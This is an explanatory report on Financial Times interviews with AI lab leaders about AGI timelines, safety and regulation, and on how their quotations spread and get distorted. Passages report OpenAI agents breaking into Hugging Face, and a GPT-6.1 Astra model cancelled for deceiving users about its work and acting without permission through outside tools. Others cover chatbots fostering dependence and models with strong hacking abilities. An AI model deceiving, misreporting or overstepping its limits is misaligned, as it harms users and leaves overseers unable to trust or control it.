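# Financial Times interviews with AI lab leaders on safety and AGI

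## The interviews, the people and how their words reach the public

The Financial Times (FT) is a daily business newspaper based in London. In 2025 and 2026, its journalists interviewed several leaders of the top artificial intelligence companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. The interviews cover how soon machines might match human abilities, what could go wrong and what governments should do about it. Other outlets quote the interviews widely, often a sentence at a time. Because the FT charges for access, many people who see the quotations never see the original articles.

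Nikkei, a private Japanese media company, has owned the whole of the FT since 2015. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*, the paper had 1.62 million paying readers in 2025 and now puts the figure at 1.9 million. Tobitt (2025), in *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024*, reported that individuals made up only about 20% of subscribers in 2024 and the rest had access through company-wide deals. An AI executive who talks to the FT therefore speaks largely to people at work, some of whom may decide whether to invest in the speaker's company or buy from it. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also used the paper to propose companies run by AI agents, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari answered him there four days later.

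### Four kinds of interview

The FT's best-known format is Lunch with the FT, a weekend profile that has run since 1994. The guest chooses the restaurant and the FT pays. Janine Gibson, the editor of FT Weekend, explained the craft to Maher over lunch in *FT Weekend editor Janine Gibson*. She said a writer should mention the restaurant about three times and the food about twice, and that the ideal guest has just left a very significant job or is about to. She was "wary" of sitting chief executives, who would include the heads of AI companies, because people that powerful are "so limited in what they can say" and those who speak often rarely have anything new to offer.

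A lunch profile describes the setting, the guest's manner and the interviewer's opinion of both, but it includes much less of the conversation. The FT's interviewer spent more than two hours with Altman in May 2025, yet the version of the profile printed in the Irish Times quotes well under a thousand of his words. Readers get a paraphrase of some of the questions and can't tell what was said before or after a given answer.

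News interviews are even narrower. The reporter picks one claim for the headline, usually a forecast or a warning, and builds the article around it with a few short supporting quotations, background and perhaps a rival's view. If the speaker attached a condition to the claim, the reporter may leave it out.

An edited Q&A includes the questions, so a reader can see whether the executive volunteered a prediction or the journalist pressed for one, and whether the executive answered the question. Editors still condense the exchange and can reorder it. The filmed "FT Interview" is the easiest form to check because viewers can hear the exact words, along with the hesitation before a date or the "maybe" that a print reporter would drop. Producers cut film as well, but viewers can be sure of what was said within an unbroken stretch.

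### The four leaders

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a non-profit in 2015 and is its chief executive. Its board fired him in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He led research at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic with colleagues in 2021. He has emphasized the dangers of AI in public more than most of his competitors have.

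Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the Gemini models. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In a message to staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), he wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time for the big picture. When he spoke to the FT before that August, he was the person responsible for Google's models.

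Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010 and later started a chatbot company, Inflection AI. Microsoft hired him in March 2024 as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and he held that job when he gave the FT his forecast about office work.

### What the FT means by AGI

All four talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means AI that matches or surpasses human abilities across most mental tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together. There is no agreed test for either. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Suleyman uses his own definitions.

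The FT has to explain AGI to its readers in half a sentence. Its Altman profile, which The Irish Times' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces under licence, defines AGI as the point "when a machine can surpass the cognitive abilities of humans", and says the machine must also reason and learn on its own. This is stricter than the common definition because the machine must surpass people, when matching them would normally be enough, and must learn independently, which many definitions don't require. It is also vaguer, since it doesn't specify which humans or how many of their abilities. Read literally, it could describe superintelligence.

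An executive's definition of AGI matters whenever they predict the year it will arrive. The title of a Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, could equally describe a forecast of AGI or of superintelligence, which are very different things to expect by the same date. Leaders can therefore disagree completely even when they give the same year, or mean much the same thing when their dates are a decade apart.

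### From the interview to the headline

The Altman profile also shows how an interview spreads. The FT published it behind its paywall as a Lunch with the FT. The Irish Times carried it on 9 May 2025 with the line "Copyright The Financial Times Limited", making it available to people who do not subscribe to the FT. A licensed text like this is the best substitute for the original, but it may be incomplete. *Three things we learned about Sam Altman by scoping his kitchen*, a post on the FT's markets blog, FT Alphaville, makes fun of the garlic pasta Altman cooked for the occasion and his use of olive oil. The Irish Times version doesn't mention the pasta, and Altman only drinks tea. Someone evidently cut the meal from this version, and may have cut some of the conversation too.

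Three days later a blogger, Reece (2025), quoted the passage in which Altman is "brimming with confidence" and seems convinced of his own destiny. The quotation matches the licensed text exactly, but the words are all the interviewer's, and a hurried reader could easily think Altman had said something similar about himself.

The headline on the Irish Times version is more misleading. It reads "OpenAI chief Sam Altman: 'This is genius-level intelligence'". In the article, Altman says of OpenAI's newly released o3 model, "People are saying like, this is . . . genius-level intelligence". He was plainly pleased to repeat it (the interviewer's verb is "gushes"), but he was passing on other people's praise, and the headline presents it as his own verdict. A secondhand report based on that headline would repeat the error, and the next outlet might well copy the report without checking the interview.

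This report treats words as a leader's own if they appear in quotation marks in the FT's text or a licensed copy, or in a recording. It attributes the rest of an FT article, including paraphrase, to the FT. A single sentence can contain both. For example, the profile says Altman prefers the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution as a comparison for AI, but only "explosion in creativity" is certainly his phrasing. The report attributes a quotation that appears only in another outlet's article to that outlet, and it does not treat a headline alone as evidence of what anyone said.

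### The FT's deal with OpenAI

The FT sells its journalism to one of the companies it covers. On 29 April 2024 it announced a "strategic partnership and licensing agreement" with OpenAI, which published its own notice, *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). Under the agreement, ChatGPT can show attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles, with links. OpenAI can use FT journalism to make its models more useful, and the two companies are to develop AI products for FT readers. The FT is also an OpenAI customer, having bought access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, for all its employees earlier that year.

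The notice is vague about training. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) states more directly that OpenAI gets both free and paywalled content to help train its technology. Neither company has disclosed the price. TechCrunch, a technology news site, understood the licence to be non-exclusive, which would leave the FT free to sell the same articles to OpenAI's competitors.

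John Ridding, then chief executive of the FT Group, argued that AI platforms should pay publishers for their material and that the FT would do better "inside the development loop" than outside it. His successor, Jon Slade, has taken this approach further. *How the Financial Times is putting audience at the heart* (Tinworth, 2026), a set of live notes from a conference that September, reports Slade saying that the FT had made many deals with AI companies. Its contracts let it cut off the live feed if a company misuses the articles or fails to credit them. Slade criticized companies that take material without paying, and described as theft a case in which the FT's tools caught a single trial account making 1.23 million access requests in eight hours.

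The Altman profile does disclose the relationship. In a passage about whether artists deserve compensation, the interviewer adds in brackets that "his company has done licensing deals with publishers, including the FT". The note doesn't date the deal, and it doesn't mention the joint products or that the FT is OpenAI's customer as well as its supplier.

In *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete*, Romero (2025) listed the FT among publishers with OpenAI contracts and asked whether such outlets can cover the company without bias. A paper that earns money from OpenAI, builds products with it and wants another lunch interview with its chief executive has several reasons to be pleasant to him, even if no manager tells a reporter to go easy. Those reasons are also relevant to the interviews with Amodei and Hassabis, who compete with Altman, and with Suleyman, who spoke for Microsoft,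 at one time OpenAI's largest financial backer.

Several points count against this. The profile is unflattering. Its author brings up Altman's firing and a board member's accusation that he had in some cases lied to the board, and introduces his answer on why society should trust a few AI executives as "a response unlikely to convince". The FT's journalists work under the paper's own editorial code, according to a notice on the website of FT Strategies, its consulting arm, although a code that a newspaper enforces on itself is only modest reassurance. And if the FT now has contracts with many AI companies, it has less reason to favour any one of them, but a broader interest in the industry doing well.

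The hostile questions are the best of these arguments, and they show that the deal did not buy a soft interview on that occasion. They can't show which subjects the FT leaves out or how it decides whom to invite. Comparing its OpenAI coverage before and after April 2024, and with that of a paper with no such contract, would be a better test. Knowing the size of the fee would also help. Against group revenue of £566 million in 2025, it could be trivial or a sum that managers would hate to lose.

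### How much AI news comes from the industry

Licensing contracts are a recent worry, but reporters relied on AI companies for their stories well before any publisher signed one. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of the sourcing, nearly twice the share of academia. The institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes that 33% as a share of articles, while its *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes it as a share of distinct sources.

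The most recent count is much larger and comes from CARMA, which sells media monitoring to companies. It covers 6,006 articles published from January to June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that more than half of the main commentators came from business, with chief executives at 30% and other senior executives at 25%. Regulators made up 22% and academics 14%. The study's summary puts chief executives at "almost half", which doesn't match its own chart and is closer to the 43% that CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives for 2025. The chart's 30% is the safer figure, but it includes chief executives from all industries, not just AI labs, so it can't be compared directly with the Reuters Institute's 33%.

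A few people get most of the coverage of AI leaders. Among the ten most prominent, Elon Musk had 30% of the coverage in the first half of 2026, Altman 28% and Amodei 17%, up from 4% the year before. Hassabis had 3%, and Suleyman was not in the ten. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries about whom they trust on AI. They trusted academics most and chief executives less, though articles quoting chief executives were more favourable to AI than those quoting any other group.

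## Sam Altman: the lunch of May 2025

Altman met the FT at his farm in Napa Valley, California, soon after OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons better than its predecessors. He called it an important step towards AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. They talked in the garden until the sun got too strong, and Altman answered several of the hardest questions on a sofa indoors. Towards the end, his husband came in with their baby son. This section uses the licensed copy of the profile in The Irish Times.

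The interviewer gives her opinion of Altman throughout. He doesn't strike her as "a man who entertains doubt", and by the end she finds him "too enthralled by his AI creation to feel menace". When she asks about the criticism that he tells people what they want to hear, "all he will admit to" is a dislike of conflict and a hard time learning to run a complex company. These remarks are evidence of how he came across over two hours, but she also steers the reader by sometimes giving her verdict before his answer.

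### His answers on safety

She asked why society should trust "a handful of AI men" to shape the future. Altman replied that AI developers were "committed to meeting the gravity of the moment with responsible technology". She called this "unlikely to convince", which is fair, because she had asked what gives a few executives the authority to decide and he answered by vouching for their intentions. He could have cited the power of OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss him, though when the board used that power in 2023, he was back within days after nearly all the employees threatened to resign.

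The interviewer also raised a statement Altman signed in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to the profile, he insists he hasn't changed his mind and thinks there will be moments when holding back may be required. This is his strongest commitment to caution in the article, and the FT paraphrases all of it. The article doesn't specify what would count as such a moment or who would decide.

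For now, Altman preferred to release tools and let people experiment with them. "The world needs to weigh in on it, very heavily," he said, and OpenAI's users could "help us decide what the limits should be". In the printed text he then describes learning the "collective value, function and preferences of humanity". He probably said "value function", without the comma, which is a term from reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) for an estimate of how good a situation is. On that reading, OpenAI could learn what humanity wants from how people use its products.

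Users can judge a product only after OpenAI releases it, and only on what they notice. Altman liked to describe ChatGPT's reach as "10 per cent of the world", which leaves nine in ten people without a say. People who love a product may also be poor judges of whether it is hurting them.

Altman said that after OpenAI added a memory feature, which let the AI draw on a user's past behaviour, he heard about people who had become too emotionally dependent on it. He imitated them: "this is my new best friend, you can never delete this version". He had "no doubt" that society would work out how to handle this, but he could also imagine "all sorts of ways that it goes really wrong".

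The interviewer was more alarmed by the prospect of AI agents talking to each other without human instructions. Altman suggested a different danger, which the FT paraphrases as an AI system so good and so trusted that it in effect controls what humans do. This could happen without a fight, because people would follow the system's advice when it was usually right, and there might never be an obvious point at which to stop. The interviewer thought that even Altman seemed alarmed by this. The only words of his that the FT quotes on it are vague, that the model "becomes just better than we sort of have a conception for", but a later interview suggests that the FT understood him correctly. The introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, says that accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional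 takeover.

### No date for AGI, and an interview from 2023

The licensed text contains no forecast of when AGI will arrive, though Altman may have given one in a part of the conversation that wasn't printed. He came closer to a forecast when speaking to the German newspaper Die Welt later in 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do".

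He had also avoided dates in an earlier FT interview, which was mostly about money. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks More Funding for Artificial General Intelligence* date it to 13 November 2023, days before the board fired him. The fullest text, *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build ‘superintelligence’*, is a repost on a markets website with no FT copyright line, so it is weaker evidence than a licensed copy. However, its wording matches the passages that PYMNTS and Fox Business's *ChatGPT company OpenAI aiming for 'superintelligence,' as it seeks more Microsoft funding* quoted from the original.

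Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI earlier that year, at a valuation of $29 billion (the FT put it at more than $250 billion by the time of the lunch). Altman expected "to raise a lot more over time" from Microsoft and others, because "training expenses are just huge". He said he divided his time between research into "how to build superintelligence" and getting the computing power to do it. The article defined AGI as software "as intelligent as humans", while the 2025 profile defined it as a machine that can surpass them. There's no sign that Altman had also adopted a stricter definition.

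Altman told the Financial Times in 2023 that predicting a new model's abilities was important for safety. OpenAI couldn't yet do this, and he said GPT-5's abilities would be "a fun guessing game" until the company trained it. A company that can't predict a model's abilities will often discover a reason to hold back only after it has built the model.

Altman also said "the biggest missing piece" in AI was the ability to produce new knowledge. Isaac Newton was never going to invent calculus just by reading about geometry or algebra, he said, and neither were OpenAI's models. This is more useful than a predicted year for AGI because it gives readers something to check. By September 2026, Altman was telling customers at a preview of OpenAI's Astra model that it would be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios.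 OpenAI then launched it as GPT-6 Astra with a welcome to the "AGI era", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### The olive oil

A video of Altman cooking accompanied the lunch profile, and FT Alphaville devoted an article to 22 seconds of it. The olive oil brand Graza sells Sizzle, a cheaper oil for cooking, and Drizzle, a finishing oil that costs $21 for half a litre. Altman fried with Drizzle while a bottle of Sizzle stood next to it. FT Alphaville also criticized his coffee machine and knife, and concluded that the kitchen is "a catalogue of inefficiency, incomprehension, and waste". TechCrunch covered the story on 12 May (Silberling, 2025, *Sam Altman apparently does not respect olive oil*). The blogger Manton Reece wrote the same day that most people were upset about the oil.

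Alphaville's joke included a serious accusation, that OpenAI burns cash so quickly it has "no time to sandbox new products or abide by laws" and that the threat of insolvency drives it forward. If so, the company can't afford to keep a promise to hold back. But Alphaville never compared this with what Altman had told the FT, and its only mention of the safety discussion is a passing reference to AI's "fearsome capabilities". Someone who knew of the lunch only through the olive oil coverage would not have learned that Altman had heard of users becoming dependent on his product, or that he accepted there might be times to hold back.

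### Holding back

In July 2025, two months after the lunch, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of a new model to run more safety tests. It had planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone could run it. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), Altman's reason was that nobody can take weights back once they are out. The company released the model that August.

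The more important cases came in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Only days earlier, its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

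OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after a delay of some weeks, and limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It planned to launch the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

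The cancellation is good evidence that Altman meant what the FT reported. OpenAI gave up a more capable product in a close race, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Alphaville's theory would not have predicted. But businesses might not have wanted a model that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions. GPT-6 Astra is the harder case because it was both dangerous and useful. OpenAI chose to delay and restrict it. In November the company announced another model in the series in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

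Users had no part in the decision to cancel, although Altman had talked in Napa about letting them help set the limits. OpenAI's researchers found the problems in internal tests, and the company decided alone. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the decision to hold back a model to an earlier stage, while it is still in training.

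Altman has also tried to involve his competitors. In September 2026 he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later company post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal reportedly leaves open where the first threshold would be, so it still doesn't settle when a lab must stop.

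### Dependence on chatbots

Thirteen months after Altman talked about users with a "new best friend", Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

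Eight more states sued in their own courts on 14 October 2026. Seven of them have a Republican attorney general: Nebraska, Kansas, Iowa, Arkansas, West Virginia, Montana and Idaho. The eighth is Arizona. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the chatbot of being a "fake friend" to users. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

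OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that "no system can be perfect", and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. The Associated Press noted in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026) that all the incidents in the suits may date from before that launch. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the teen protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers.

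The states still have to prove their claims, many of which go well beyond emotional dependence. At the lunch, more than a year before any state sued, Altman described the problem openly when he could have kept quiet. But the states argue that the harms were foreseeable, and he told the newspaper that he could foresee some of them. He also said that "we, society" would find a way through, which left unclear how much of the work belonged to OpenAI.

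### "Sailing in unknown waters"

At the end of the lunch, the interviewer asked whether Altman felt threatened by a future in which machines are cleverer than people, or at least feared it for his son. "Do you think you're smarter than o3 right now? I don't," he replied, adding that he felt "completely unbothered". He sounded less relaxed that September, when Roytburg (2025) reported in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* that the weight of AI was keeping Altman up at night.

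A year after the lunch, just before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He said models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In the FT's account of the lunch, holding back might be necessary one day, but he now suspected that "from here on" OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend.

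Altman was cautious but not pessimistic. "I don't want to go too doomer here," he said, and "It has all gone quite well so far." That was a generous summary so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. He attributed his caution to the general speed of progress and declined to draw large conclusions from the break-in alone.

The shift from "unbothered" to "sobering" is partly due to the questions. The FT asked how he felt about a future among cleverer machines, while Axios asked about models that OpenAI was about to sell. Warnings like these are also good advertising. In the same interview he promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", and he had told another journalist that he wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company". His remark about pacing is more informative than his change of mood, because outsiders can compare it with what the company releases. Less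 than four weeks after he made that remark, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

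## Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei: investment, scaling and regulation

Hassabis and Amodei have each given the FT at least two interviews more than a year apart, so readers can see where they changed their minds. Hassabis still holds the same view of AI investment but now expects AGI sooner. Amodei still thinks democracies should lead in AI, and now also wants governments to regulate companies like his own.

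### Hassabis on "grifting"

At the end of March 2024, Hassabis complained to the FT that the billions of dollars going into AI start-ups had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype and maybe some grifting", as in cryptocurrency. The fullest text outside the paywall is Today in the Markets' *Huge AI funding leads to hype and 'grifting', warns DeepMind's Hassabis*, a repost with no FT copyright line. Its wording matches the quotations in Sloan's *Is AI the new crypto?* (2024), except that Sloan shortened one of them. In the repost, Hassabis says the hype "clouds the science and the research, which is phenomenal". Sloan left out "which is phenomenal" and went on to ask whether AI was a bubble.

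Hassabis was worried that talk of things that are "just not real" would hide what AI had already done. His main example was AlphaFold, which more than a million biologists were using. "In a way, AI's not hyped enough", he said. He wanted researchers to build AGI by the scientific method, which the FT contrasted with Silicon Valley's "hacker approach". His complaint about hype was convenient, since Google funded DeepMind and the start-ups raising so much money were its competitors.

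Hassabis said there was "about a 50 per cent chance" of AGI arriving in the next decade, and that it still needed one or two critical breakthroughs. He welcomed the first international safety summits and the new British and American AI safety institutes, but added that "we need to hurry" because the technology was improving exponentially.

### Davos, January 2026

Hassabis was still unhappy about start-up funding when he met the FT at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In the licensed copy of the article, he calls some seed rounds, the first large sums that investors put into a new company, "bubble-like", but says Google would be fine if the bubble burst. ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of an 'AI bubble'* reports his reasons more fully. He said Google makes its own AI chips and has profitable products to fall back on, so it would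 be in "a great position" even in a "retrenchment". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive and Hassabis's boss, was less sure and had told the BBC that "no company is going to be immune, including us".

On 26 January, a columnist for the British opinion site UnHerd (2026) wrote that Hassabis "gave the game away" by telling the FT: "Of course, Google has deep enough pockets to ride this one out." That sentence isn't in the licensed article. It is also missing from an account of the interview in The Ticker, a New York student newspaper, which seems to draw on the FT's 20-minute video. No other outlet appears to have quoted it, and there is no public transcript of the video to check. Hassabis may have said it on camera, or it may be a summary of his "we will be fine" presented as a quotation. For now it is safer to attribute the words to UnHerd.

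The columnist used the line to predict that Google could outlast all its rivals, overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic as it overtook the early web companies AltaVista and Yahoo. The prediction depends on Google's profits rather than the quotation, and Hassabis did mention those profits to other journalists.

Hassabis also told the FT that the US was only about six months ahead of China, and that companies should develop AI responsibly. The Ticker quotes him as saying "society is right to be worried", and reports that he thinks companies with many users have a duty to be careful. He thought they could reduce the backlash by showing clear benefits in science and medicine. These statements don't commit Google to any specific action. In the same interview he described a "ferocious, intense competition", and competition is the reason companies usually give for not slowing down.

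### When Hassabis expects AGI

The Ticker reports that Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away and quotes him as saying "I think 2030 is probably the earliest". The licensed article gives no date for AGI, so both remarks probably come from the video.

They fit what he told other people in Davos that week. On a panel with Amodei, he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's, according to Fortune (2026). heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* summarizes an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in which he also said five to ten years. He defined AGI there as a system with all human cognitive abilities, and stressed the "all". It should be able to propose a groundbreaking conjecture as Einstein did, which he considered much harder than solving an equation or proving somebody else's conjecture. He said today's models had a "goldfish brain"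 because they forget what they look up once a session ends. He said they also needed to plan further ahead and pick out what matters in the information they are given.

By May he sounded more confident. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible. Axios reported that he "still" expected it around 2030, but in January he had described 2030 as "probably the earliest" date. His reason for the change was that AI agents were now working and the industry seemed to have found the right technical path.

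Hassabis told staff in August that AGI felt "close at hand", which was more dramatic than his forecasts but less useful, because the phrase could mean 2027 or 2031. If his 2024 estimate meant an even chance by 2034, his expected date has become about four years earlier in a little over two years. That is a large change, given that he told the FT in 2024 that his timeline had hardly moved since he founded DeepMind.

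### Amodei on democracies, December 2024

Amodei's first interview was an edited Q&A about *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay he had published that October. The essay describes what could go right with AI in fields from medicine to government. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* notes that some of this could begin as early as 2026. Amodei avoids the term AGI in the essay and writes about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

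The Q&A also covered his belief that democracies must keep the lead in AI. In the essay, he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, build AI quickly and keep the chips from adversaries. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Anthropic repeated the argument after the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and warned that very powerful systems could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

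The weakness of Amodei's plan is that democracies would have to hurry. He hoped that a lead would let them set the terms on which everyone else gets AI, and a country well ahead can slow down for safety and still lead. But if Hassabis is right that the American lead is about six months, the US could slow down only briefly before losing it.

By January 2026, Amodei was also worried about how democracies might use AI. In his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that they should use it only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The FT's report on the essay, which The Irish Times (2026) carried under licence, quotes his warning that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

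### Lunch after Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from the public and gave about forty large companies access so they could fix their own software. A week or so later, Amodei had lunch in San Francisco with John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor. *Right problem, wrong solution* (Browne, 2026) quotes several passages of the resulting profile.

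Amodei proposed "regulating AI the way you regulate cars and aeroplanes". Both are enormously valuable, he said, but "if they aren't built right, they can kill you". Lapshin and Kotova of the investment site Oninvest report that he wanted mandatory testing to standards set by a third party, and suggested the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the AI industry funds. The tests would be like checking that a car has brakes, airbags and seat belts. Anthropic helped to found the forum, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it is hardly independent of the industry, though it is independent of any single company.

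He also suspected that open-source models and Chinese developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months, or between October 2026 and April 2027. Browne puts this forecast in quotation marks, but Lapshin and Kotova report it in almost the same words without them, so the wording is probably Thornhill's. If he is right, Anthropic gained little time by withholding the model. The forecast also raises a problem for Amodei's car-style standards, because an American testing law couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model as dangerous as Mythos for anyone to download.

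Amodei had no doubts about scaling. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling* quotes him as saying, "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow." He thought the "big blob of compute" had a long way to go. This is his old nickname for the idea that models improve mainly because developers use more computing power and data, and that clever methods matter less. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors would have welcomed this view.

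Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, a longer timeline than Suleyman gave the Financial Times. At the lunch he said companies couldn't play down this disruption and had to produce benefits large enough to help people through it. He accepted that the public had reason to doubt those benefits. "Is that just propaganda?" he asked on the doubters' behalf, then answered that "we actually have to make it happen". A few weeks later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing the narrative on jobs.

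The number is easy to distort. Fortune had reported from Davos that Amodei expected 50% of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years, with no mention of "entry-level". The omission probably turned a forecast about entry-level jobs into one about all white-collar jobs.

### "Big Computing Coma"

The fullest free account of the lunch is also the least reliable for quotations. Oninvest's article carries a note that AI translated it and a human editor checked it. Amodei's English had therefore gone into another language and come back:

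| Amodei's words in English-language reports | The same words after translation |
|---|---|
| "big blob of compute" | "Big Computing Coma" |
| "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow" | "A rainbow has no end. There is only a rainbow" |
| "If they aren't built right, they can kill you" | "If they're not created correctly, they can kill" |
| "diffuse at the speed of trust" | "only spread at the speed of trust" |

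The word "coma" probably came from translating "blob" through Russian, which the writers' names suggest was the intermediate language. A translator could have used *kom*, a lump, which in some sentences becomes *koma*, also the Russian word for a coma. The article also dates the boom that followed the American Civil War to the 1970s and 1980s, a century late.

The other changes are harder to notice. Amodei did not say "A rainbow has no end", but a reader would have no reason to suspect the quotation, because it is good English and means much the same as the original. Oninvest's article puts the line about brakes and airbags in quotation marks, but its wording went through the same process. The article is a reliable source for Amodei's general position on testing, but any of its quotations may differ from his exact words.

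### Does regulation suit Anthropic?

In a passage that Browne quotes, Thornhill wrote that Amodei's tone annoys many people in Silicon Valley, who point out that his principles happen to suit his company's business. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, likewise argues that Amodei's doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition.

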